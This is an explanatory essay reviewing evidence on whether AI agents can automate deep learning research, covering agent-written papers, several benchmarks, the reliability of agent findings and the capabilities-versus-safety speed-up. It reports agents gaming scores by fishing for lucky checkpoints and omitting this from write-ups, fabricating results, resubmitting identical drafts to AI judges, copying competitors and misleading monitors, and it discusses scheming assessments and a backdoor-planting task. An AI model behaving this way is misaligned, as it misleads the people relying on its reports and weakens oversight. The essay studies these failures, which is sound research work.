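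The other question was about TabPFN and similar models, which read a table of labeled rows and predict the labels of new rows in a single pass, without training for the particular task. Their accuracy can fall without warning if the new rows come from a different population. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, using only unlabeled new data. The alarm should stay silent if the data changes but the predictions are as good as before, as might happen when a hospital starts recording weight in kilograms instead of pounds. The agent also had to explain why its method worked on this type of network and would work less well, or not at all, on others.

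The persona question is fairly close to deep learning science, since it concerns what fine-tuning changes inside a network and how the effects generalize. The TabPFN question is closer to engineering, apart from the explanation it requires. Neither question starts from a training phenomenon such as grokking, and their experiments are more expensive. One stage of the persona project took about seven GPU-hours per seed, or $14 at $2 an hour, while a run of Ootani's tiny grokking model costs less than two cents. Agents might do better on questions where they can afford to repeat every experiment.

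### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the persona paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper. Their scores were:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

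The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the network, such as its attention to the labeled rows, and found that none worked as an alarm. Nguyen had found the same in earlier work, so these results were probably right. But from these tests the agent concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the network's internals, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also reported that an alarm can't detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs look the same. This is true of any alarm that sees only the inputs, so it hardly needs experiments.

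The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the network's predictions. On artificial changes to the data, the alarm scored 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and beat two existing methods. On real changes it scored 0.60. Nguyen thought the alarm was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. The agent had also written its own version of one of the competing methods, although the original code was public, so it is uncertain whether the alarm was better even on artificial changes.

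The persona agent did better on originality. Africa was interested in its finding that a model can pick up the style of misaligned answers without becoming misaligned. This was unexpected because training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. But Africa also suspected that the agent failed to produce other kinds of bad behavior because its training sets were too small. That could also explain this result.

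Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by how smoothly the agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. They also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. So the agents started about where the human researchers had, and went wrong later.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five recurring failures, including poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. The persona agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. This is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed. Africa noted that the results didn't hold when the agent went up to ten traits.

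The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. For example, it objected that the persona agent had hand-picked its traits and chosen the most favorable case possible. Africa suggested taking the traits from an established personality model such as the Big Five. The agent mostly responded to such objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. In Africa's words, its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

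The agents also didn't start again when a project was failing. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with over 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then spent the rest of the time on a negative result. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first and dropped them after small, weak tests, so they tended to end up with their least interesting ones. The instructions may have made this worse, since they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

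Both agents also managed their time and money badly. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It spent just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One of them declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A person would probably have kept working. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but neither seemed to take that into account.

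The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules it was given at the start. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one used it.

The agents did much better at engineering, resolving every technical problem except a bug in OpenClaw itself. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Nine of the eleven coauthors who answered a survey question beforehand had expected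 to see an agent get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

### A second model and scaffold

A poor scaffold can make a model seem less capable than it is, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, an outer program had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

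Forcing the agent to continue got it to spend its full $3,000, but it did so in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with nearly 100 hours left. It began scaling up its best candidate only after most of the money was gone. The agent did find a real dataset whose population had shifted, whereas the first TabPFN agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. So at least in this run, being forced to continue didn't improve the agent's judgment about what to do next.

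After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, the same mistake the research agents made with their data, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

### How much two papers can show

Before the experiment, twelve coauthors estimated the chance that the graders would give an agent's paper at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%. If that estimate were right, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections alone are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The scores are more informative, since neither paper came close to a weak accept.

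The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa remarked in a side note to the review that the agent's paper missed the point of the human one, a comparison a blind reviewer couldn't make. Africa and Nguyen also coauthored the evaluation. Still, most of their complaints are about things anyone can check, such as the word lists and the generalization from a few failed signals to all possible ones.

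Some of the organizers also had a view to defend. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. They invited collaborators who disagree with them, and they want critics to help run future evaluations.

The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The two projects failed in much the same way despite the different number of restarts, so the restarts probably weren't the main cause.

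### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, a test built by the research group Epoch AI, compares measured results, so it relies less on opinions about what makes a good paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents got 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch then compared the gain with that of a recent human invention that the models had never seen. The task is still open in one important respect, because agents have to decide what to try without any hint from the score, which only shows whether a method works.

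The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a model writes a solution and learns only whether it passed, not which part was wrong. SDPO also uses the error message. When the model is shown this message, it can usually judge better what each next word of its solution should have been. SDPO trains the model to make those improved predictions without the message, which gives it a correction at every word.

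Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. To account for the slowdown, Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time. It also excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself. These adjustments reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to.

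The gains that Epoch left out came from lucky scores, which both agents got by rerunning nearly identical training. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average, when judged by the best of ten runs. Both agents knew this, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

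Kirgis and colleagues found no such cheating, and in their second experiment GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result. The model may have behaved so differently in the two tests because InnovationEval gave it a score to raise, while in the shadow evaluation it could still write a paper about an idea that failed.

### When the agent already knows the answer

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could not use these models to test whether agents can invent the method, but it could use them to test whether agents can carry out a published method.

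None of the agents matched the original score. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account of the method didn't mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. Claude Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

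Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. This corrects the impression from the shadow evaluations, in which the engineering looked nearly solved. Code can run for days without crashing and still implement a method badly, and a new training method often depends on details that are easy to get slightly wrong.

But the results don't completely separate execution from judgment. Fable 5.1 may have made a mistake in the code, or it may have had a nearly correct version and abandoned it too soon. Abandoning it too soon would be the same failure as rejecting six TabPFN approaches in 14 hours. The inventors of SDPO could inspect the abandoned code to see how far it was from working.

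SDPO is also a hard comparison, because it is a single paper that Epoch chose knowing that the method worked. Many capable researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would fail to invent something as good, and some might fail to reproduce it. Without human attempts under the same conditions, the 15% figure only compares the agents with one successful paper, and the typical researcher may also fall far short of that paper's result.

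### Choosing between proposals

Most of a project's value depends on a decision made before anyone writes code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark for one such decision, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs whose labels the researchers were highly confident in.

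Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's score is only just distinguishable from guessing.

The low score is surprising, because models have become much better at mathematics and programming. The test's design may partly explain it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the human researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. Both the model and the researchers might choose better if they could check whether somebody had already done the proposed experiment.

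TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Even so, it casts some doubt on the idea, drawn from the shadow evaluations, that developers might use AI reviews as a training signal for research quality. The AI reviewers in those evaluations kept rejecting the agents' drafts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers the human papers would have been a simple way to check whether they reject everything.

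Poor research taste matters less when an agent can test ideas quickly. On Anthropic's scored tasks, giving agents starting ideas from humans made no detectable difference, probably because an agent could test another idea every couple of hours. When the question is open, a bad choice can take up the whole six days.

### When agents have to build their own measure

FrontierML, a benchmark from the startup Synthetic Sciences, falls between a scored task and an open question. An agent gets a machine learning problem and 12 hours with powerful GPUs. It can't see the final test, so it has to decide how to measure its own progress and how far to trust those measurements. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), the 25 problems include reinforcement learning, self-distillation and training language models without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients.

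An agent that picks a lucky run or tunes its method to a badly chosen measure, as agents did in InnovationEval, will probably lose its advantage on the hidden test. Of five models, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 0.523 on a normalized scale, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 problems.

This poor result is hard to interpret because it depends on where Synthetic Sciences set the level, and Radar Digital gives no human scores for comparison. Twelve hours is also short for problems like training without backpropagation, which researchers have worked on for years. The startup is releasing 15 of the problems with full records of what the agents did. Those records may be more useful than the average score, since they could show whether agents chose bad measures, or chose good ones but failed to improve their scores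 on them.

### Newer models

FrontierML is the only one of these tests of whole projects to include models from November 2026. The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. InnovationEval's clean comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the newest models in its later runs were GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. None of these runs included Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, Fable 5's failure there is weaker evidence about what the underlying model could do.

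Some of the supporting evidence is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their agents' inability to change course with results on a complex board game, where models such as Opus 4.8 played 30 times, kept notes and didn't improve. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten games. Learning from failed attempts is much of what the TabPFN agent couldn't do, so there is reason to expect better results from a new run. However, a board game gives clearer feedback than a failed experiment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that neither model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

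Progress on open questions will be hard to measure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models, but they can't reuse the persona project because the human paper is now public and future models may have been trained on it. Each round therefore needs new unpublished papers, so a better grade could reflect a better agent, an easier question or a more lenient reviewer. Running an old model and a new one on the same unpublished question would separate these explanations, but it would take another few thousand dollars and several more days of an expert's time.

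## Whether findings produced by agents can be trusted and checked

The case for automating deep learning science depends on its results being easy to check. For a single result this is mostly true, because anyone with the code can repeat a training run. But agents produce hundreds of results, and many will be wrong even if every agent is honest and every program works.

### Luck in large numbers

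Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses about how networks train, and 50 are true. Their experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (their power) and wrongly report one 5% of the time when there is none. The agents will report 0.8 × 50 = 40 true findings and 0.05 × 950, or about 48, false ones, so more than half of their findings will be wrong.

Repeating the 88 successful experiments with new seeds solves most of this problem. At the same error rates, 32 true findings and about 2 false ones remain, and the repeats add only 9% to the number of experiments. Choosing hypotheses that are more likely to be true would also help. If 200 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the first round alone would produce 160 true findings and 40 false ones.

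Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't catch errors that every run shares. If one bug caused 10 of the 48 false findings, all 10 would pass the repeat along with about 2 of the others, and over a quarter of the findings that passed would be false. A clean held-out test set catches some of these shared errors. For example, it would expose a leak in one of The AI Scientist's grokking papers, where the network may have trained on swapped versions of its test pairs. A faulty measurement, such as the rounding error behind slingshots, can pass both checks.

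The highest score among many methods also tends to overstate how good that method is. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each score equals the true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then exceed the true quality by about 2.6σ on average. If σ is 2 points, the best of the 150 methods will look about 5 points better than it is. The excess grows slowly with the number of methods, reaching only 3.2σ for 1,000. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the name to language models that improve themselves.

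Retraining with the winning method on new seeds, and counting only the new scores, removes this bias. A high score can come from a lucky training run or from test questions that happen to suit the network, and testing the same network on new, held-out questions corrects only for the second. A network that still scores well may be good because its training run was lucky, even if the method that produced it is not good.

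A held-out test also stops being held out once someone uses it to make a choice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the full paper on Anthropic's ten alignment failures, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used their held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so they count only the later Petri audit as the final test of that method.

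*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), an audit of studies on self-improving AI, found that 73% reported a single run or didn't give the number of runs. Repeating a whole self-improvement loop is expensive, which probably explains some of the missing reruns.

Another option is to correct for luck during the search. Gençay (2026) tried this in *Can a search hold its own bar?* with agents that look for trading strategies. A strategy counts as a discovery only if its score exceeds √V × K(N), where √V is the spread of all the scores so far and K(N) is the number of standard deviations that the luckiest of N attempts would typically reach. With this threshold, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery. Without it, all 16 searches reported a discovery, yet no group of searches had a clearly positive result on new data.

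An agent could lower the bar by submitting dull variations of earlier attempts. After 100 attempts, one more average score cuts the measured spread by about 0.5% but raises K by only 0.1%, so the bar falls. To prevent this, Gençay fixes a minimum spread in advance and never lets the bar go down. Markets are much noisier than most training runs, so an agent studying neural networks should find real effects more often, but it could lower the bar in the same way.

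### Papers without their code

Statistical corrections can't help if the reported numbers never came from an experiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, built a simple scaffold called ResearchArena to see how common this is. They gave three agents 13 computer science topics and three attempts at each topic, which produced 117 papers. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code running K2.5.

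An automated reviewer that saw only the papers could barely tell good ones from bad ones. Among human-written papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, it gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 out of 10 and rejected papers 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 from the automated reviewer, which is therefore only weak evidence that they are as good as ordinary submissions.

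Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. The average score fell by 0.85 for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. These drops are weak evidence because the reviewers changed along with the information they had. Kimi Code was a lenient reviewer and gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, while Codex gave them 2.9.

A manual check provides better evidence. Two of the researchers went through each paper and its files together and found three main kinds of failure: fabrication, experiments too small to support the conclusions, and plans that the agent only partly carried out.

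| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: results or settings that don't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabrication: false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan only partly carried out | 18% | 21% | 33% |

One Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. In one Kimi Code project, the program hard-coded the desired results and added random variation to them to produce its "measurements". Someone reading only the papers would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

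A program could catch many such mismatches by comparing a paper's tables with its results files, which supports the view that this field is easy to check. Experiments that are too small are harder to catch automatically. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but it often ran pilot studies on a single small dataset, and somebody has to judge when that is too little. Better hardware didn't fix this. When Codex repeated its GPU projects on eight H100s, its average score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. All three models are now well behind the frontier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents fabricate results.

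Reviewers need the logs and code as well as the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors detected problems much more accurately when they had both. One such problem was running many experiments and reporting only the best, which is obvious from a complete log but very hard to detect from a paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit in which accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone, hardly better than guessing, to 81.5% with the records of the work.

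### More output than anyone can read

Reading the records that agents produce takes time. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact runs groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours. One run produces a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result, and a leaderboard ranks them by their scores on a hidden test. If a researcher needs an hour for each submission, checking the run takes about five working weeks.

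This is made harder by the agents' descriptions, which turn into private jargon as a run goes on. One typical title ends with a claim to complete "the keying x meta 2x2". To find out what an agent is doing, the team copies its conversation partway through the run and asks the copy about its goal. The copy could lie, as Arcadia Impact points out, but its answers are often surprisingly frank.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts, such as one combining "red", "dog" and "triangle", so that it could fill in missing features. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had deliberately exploited the winner's curse by submitting more than ten near-identical versions in a row, because the leaderboard counted only its best score.

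In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger) so that later fine-tuning wouldn't remove it. The score turned out to be useless because the agents reached the maximum almost at once. They then invented harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact thinks the agents turned to the purpose of the task once they couldn't raise the score. One task isn't much evidence for this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also reported its failures more honestly when it had no score to raise.

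The worst run was graded by an even less suitable score. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have taken over the AI safety community, and AI judges graded the drafts. The agents soon discovered that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, and began resubmitting identical drafts, hoping for a higher grade. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. The team asked them to try new things, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but the agents always went back to resubmitting. Asking for a one-sided post may have encouraged this behavior, and Arcadia Impact plans to test that.

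The researcher was also wrong to dismiss a rerun of this task entirely. One agent restarted with no memory of the contest and collected some real data, at least until it lost first place.

Arcadia Impact finds it hard to predict which tasks will lead to cheating. But reruns of the same task converged on the same strategies and failures, even when the team switched from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. A short trial run might reveal much of the cheating to expect on a task. AI monitors can't yet replace people in reading the runs, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents are not good enough at locating cheating in research runs.

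### Ten papers with one mistake

Both runs on the blog post also arrived at the same main piece of evidence without anyone suggesting it. Agents noticed that a test in Inspect, a framework for evaluating AI models, uses a Claude model by default, and then calculated how many of the framework's code changes Claude had written. Treating the two runs as independent confirmation would count the same idea twice.

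In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see a serious danger in such overlap. They worry about a developer that uses agents to assess whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Testing this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm would be unsafe, so researchers have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, into one estimate.

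Their example is a set of ten papers by agents, each giving some evidence that the model is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent papers multiply those odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which cuts the chance of scheming to 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and provide no evidence if it is false, the chance of scheming is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. This is about fifty times as high, even though no paper contains a mistake in its data or code.

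Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to overlap more than people's do, because copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods. Training agents on human approval also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because it removes the ones that reviewers notice.

Extra output does little to help. If *n* results have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

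n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.3, ten results are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3.

Bowkis and colleagues report no measurement of ρ for agents or for people. There is some evidence that agents think alike. Chen and colleagues found that 95% of the agents' methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the agents in each run had read the same literature survey, and human researchers also follow fashions.

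The argument is much weaker for training phenomena that anyone can reproduce. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing, especially in fields such as physics where hypotheses are easy to test. An agent's beliefs about grokking don't affect what happens when it trains a network with a new seed. If one agent wrongly reports that graphics processors suppress grokking, a second copy with the same biases can run more seeds and get the opposite result. A wrong theory of grokking also does little harm before it is corrected, whereas a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

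Shared biases matter more when agents choose and interpret experiments. For example, copies of one model might all overlook the rounding behind slingshots. Varying the number format and the software would help. So would using models from different developers, although those models were trained on many of the same papers.

The warning applies fully when someone uses a finding about training to judge whether a large model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a detailed understanding of generalization could help researchers predict whether an agent trained on easy-to-check tasks will also do well on hard-to-check ones. An undetected mistake in deep learning science would then carry over into the safety assessment.

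### Writing the method down first

One remedy is to make agents commit to a method before they see its results. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the system froze each agent's short paper on a method and published it unchanged alongside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. The evaluator scored only the exact code that a monitor had read and approved.

The monitors worked fairly well. Only one of the 39 methods with confirmed cheating reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Ten of the 39 involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. But these are only the cases the monitors caught, and Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The monitor that approved the code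 was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots.

A frozen plan is useful only if someone compares the final report with it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the first drafts of five agent-written papers and reproduced the reported numbers. The main faults were in the interpretation. One agent tested whether a set of embeddings improved a model, and planned control runs with scrambled embeddings and other random seeds. The controls changed the results as much as the real embeddings did, but the agent still presented the change as a finding in its abstract, ignoring its own earlier rule for when to qualify such a claim.

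Other systems build this comparison into the process. In *rTaste* (2026), one agent registers an experiment, a separate model carries it out, and an auditor lists every difference between the plan and what actually ran. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a record that links each claim to its sources, code and experiments. In its audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of claims still didn't match their evidence, depending on the task and the kind of evidence. Three comparison systems did worse. Even at a 3.6% rate, a paper with 20 claims would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one mismatch.

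### Agents that replicate research

Agents can also replicate work done by people or by other agents. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this. They made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and on AI for science, removing one results figure for each task. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the missing figure, usually at a smaller scale than the original. Faraday is a model with 27 billion weights that hands the programming to Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5.

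Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. On new tasks from AI for science, which are a fairer test, it beat both on 60%. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than that of Codex working alone.

The agents also differed in their research habits. In a task about predicting the forces on atoms, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt used one seed. In another task, Faraday ran the evolutionary search that the original paper was about, while the competing agent wrote in a plausible result without running the search.

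These scores come from an AI judge, which makes them less certain. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank some of the same attempts and measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, and the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. If there are no ties, the judge and an expert put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, and two experts did so 65% of the time. They deliberately chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already rated Faraday far ahead in all 41.

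A more basic problem with the training is that the judge rewards a replication partly for resembling the original figure and partly for supporting the paper's claim. An agent trained this way could learn to confirm whatever a paper reports, even when the result is false. A sensible improvement would be to add papers with known errors and reward the agent for failing to reproduce them.

Another approach, used in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), is to give agents that check interpretability research the plan and the code but not the report, so they can't copy its findings. The agents also test whether the findings hold for another model or for new data.

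Separate runs also need separate files. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, asked agents to discover the laws of simulated worlds. Some agents looked for the answers in the logs of earlier attempts, so repeated runs were no longer independent evidence. The researchers now isolate each run.

Automated tests of published claims also need human checking. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes agents that test claims by running new experiments on the original code, and states that a passing verdict does not certify a claim. The only human review of its findings came from one tested paper's authors, who confirmed two errors in their work.

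### Validation as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. In biology, for example, an agent can propose a hypothesis in minutes, but cells still take time to grow. The essay treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can do much of the checking. Even there, Thang Luong, who led work on the company's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

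Findings in deep learning are easier to check than those in biology but harder to check than proofs in mathematics. At the scale of the grokking experiments, agents can do much of the validation themselves. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, rerunning the experiments with new seeds cuts the list from 88 findings to 34 before a person has read anything. But a rerun confirms only that the numbers recur, which is less than a proof checker does when it confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A person still has to decide whether the 34 experiments measured what they were supposed to and whether any of the findings explains a phenomenon. At a day per finding, that would take almost seven working weeks.

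Reruns are also expensive with larger models. Repeating a run of 400 GPU-hours with 20 new seeds would cost $16,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Google DeepMind, which develops research agents and so benefits from their wider use, wants governments to fund more laboratories for testing AI-generated ideas. The equivalent for deep learning science would be to fund computing time reserved for replication and pay researchers to check the results.

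## Whether capabilities research would speed up just as much

Paying for replication would give alignment researchers more findings they can rely on. But the same agents can look for ways to make models more capable, and understanding today's systems helps safety less if developers soon replace them with much stronger ones.

### Counting science in years

Suppose that at today's pace AI would take T years to reach some worrying level of capability. If AI speeds up capabilities research *b* times, that level arrives after T/*b* years. If AI also speeds up deep learning science *a* times, the science done by then is worth

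*a*T/*b*

of today's years. With T = 10 and *b* = 2, the level arrives after five years. If *a* = 4, those five years produce 20 years' worth of science, twice as much as without AI. If *a* = 1.5, they produce only 7.5 years' worth. Every deep learning scientist is then working 50% faster, and the field still understands less when the level arrives than if nobody had used AI for research.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the answer is always T, so in this model a uniform speed-up makes no difference to how much science gets done in time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a uniform speed-up matters little.

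The model leaves out several things that could matter. Faster research doesn't speed up legislatures, so a uniform doubling gives them five years to respond instead of ten. The model also holds *a* and *b* constant, but *a* could rise later than *b*. If *b* jumps to 5 at once, the level arrives after two years. With *a* also at 5 throughout, those two years would produce 10 years' worth of science. If *a* stays at 1 for the first year and is 5 for the second, they produce only 1 + 5 = 6, so the one-year delay loses four years' worth of science.

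How useful a year of science is also depends on when it happens. Some experiments need the most capable models, so researchers can only run them near the end. *a* and *b* probably affect each other too, because a finding about how networks train can help people build stronger ones.

The ratio also affects the share of effort that developers must spend on safety, sometimes called the safety tax. Suppose that staying safe takes one unit of science for every nine units of capabilities research, and that output is proportional to effort. If *a* = *b*, developers have to spend 10% of their effort on the science. If *a* is half of *b*, the share is 18%, and if *a* is twice *b*, it is about 5%.

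According to an essay on how this tax might change over time, it is likely to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. Earlier systems are too weak to cause an existential catastrophe easily, and by the time much stronger ones exist, AI will probably have worked out a good deal about how to align them. In between, AI may have automated some fields far beyond human level and hardly touched others. Capabilities research could well be one of the first fields automated because it has better metrics. The essay suggests that this advantage may fade, since an AI that understands a field deeply enough could use its own judgment as the metric. If that happened only after the peak, it would be too late to help when the tax is highest.

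### Anthropic's pace of improvement

The best evidence about *b* is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

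METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. That range makes a large difference here. If T = 10 years at the earlier pace and *a* = 2, there is time for about 15 years' worth of science if *b* = 1.3, but less than 7 if *b* = 3.

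The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

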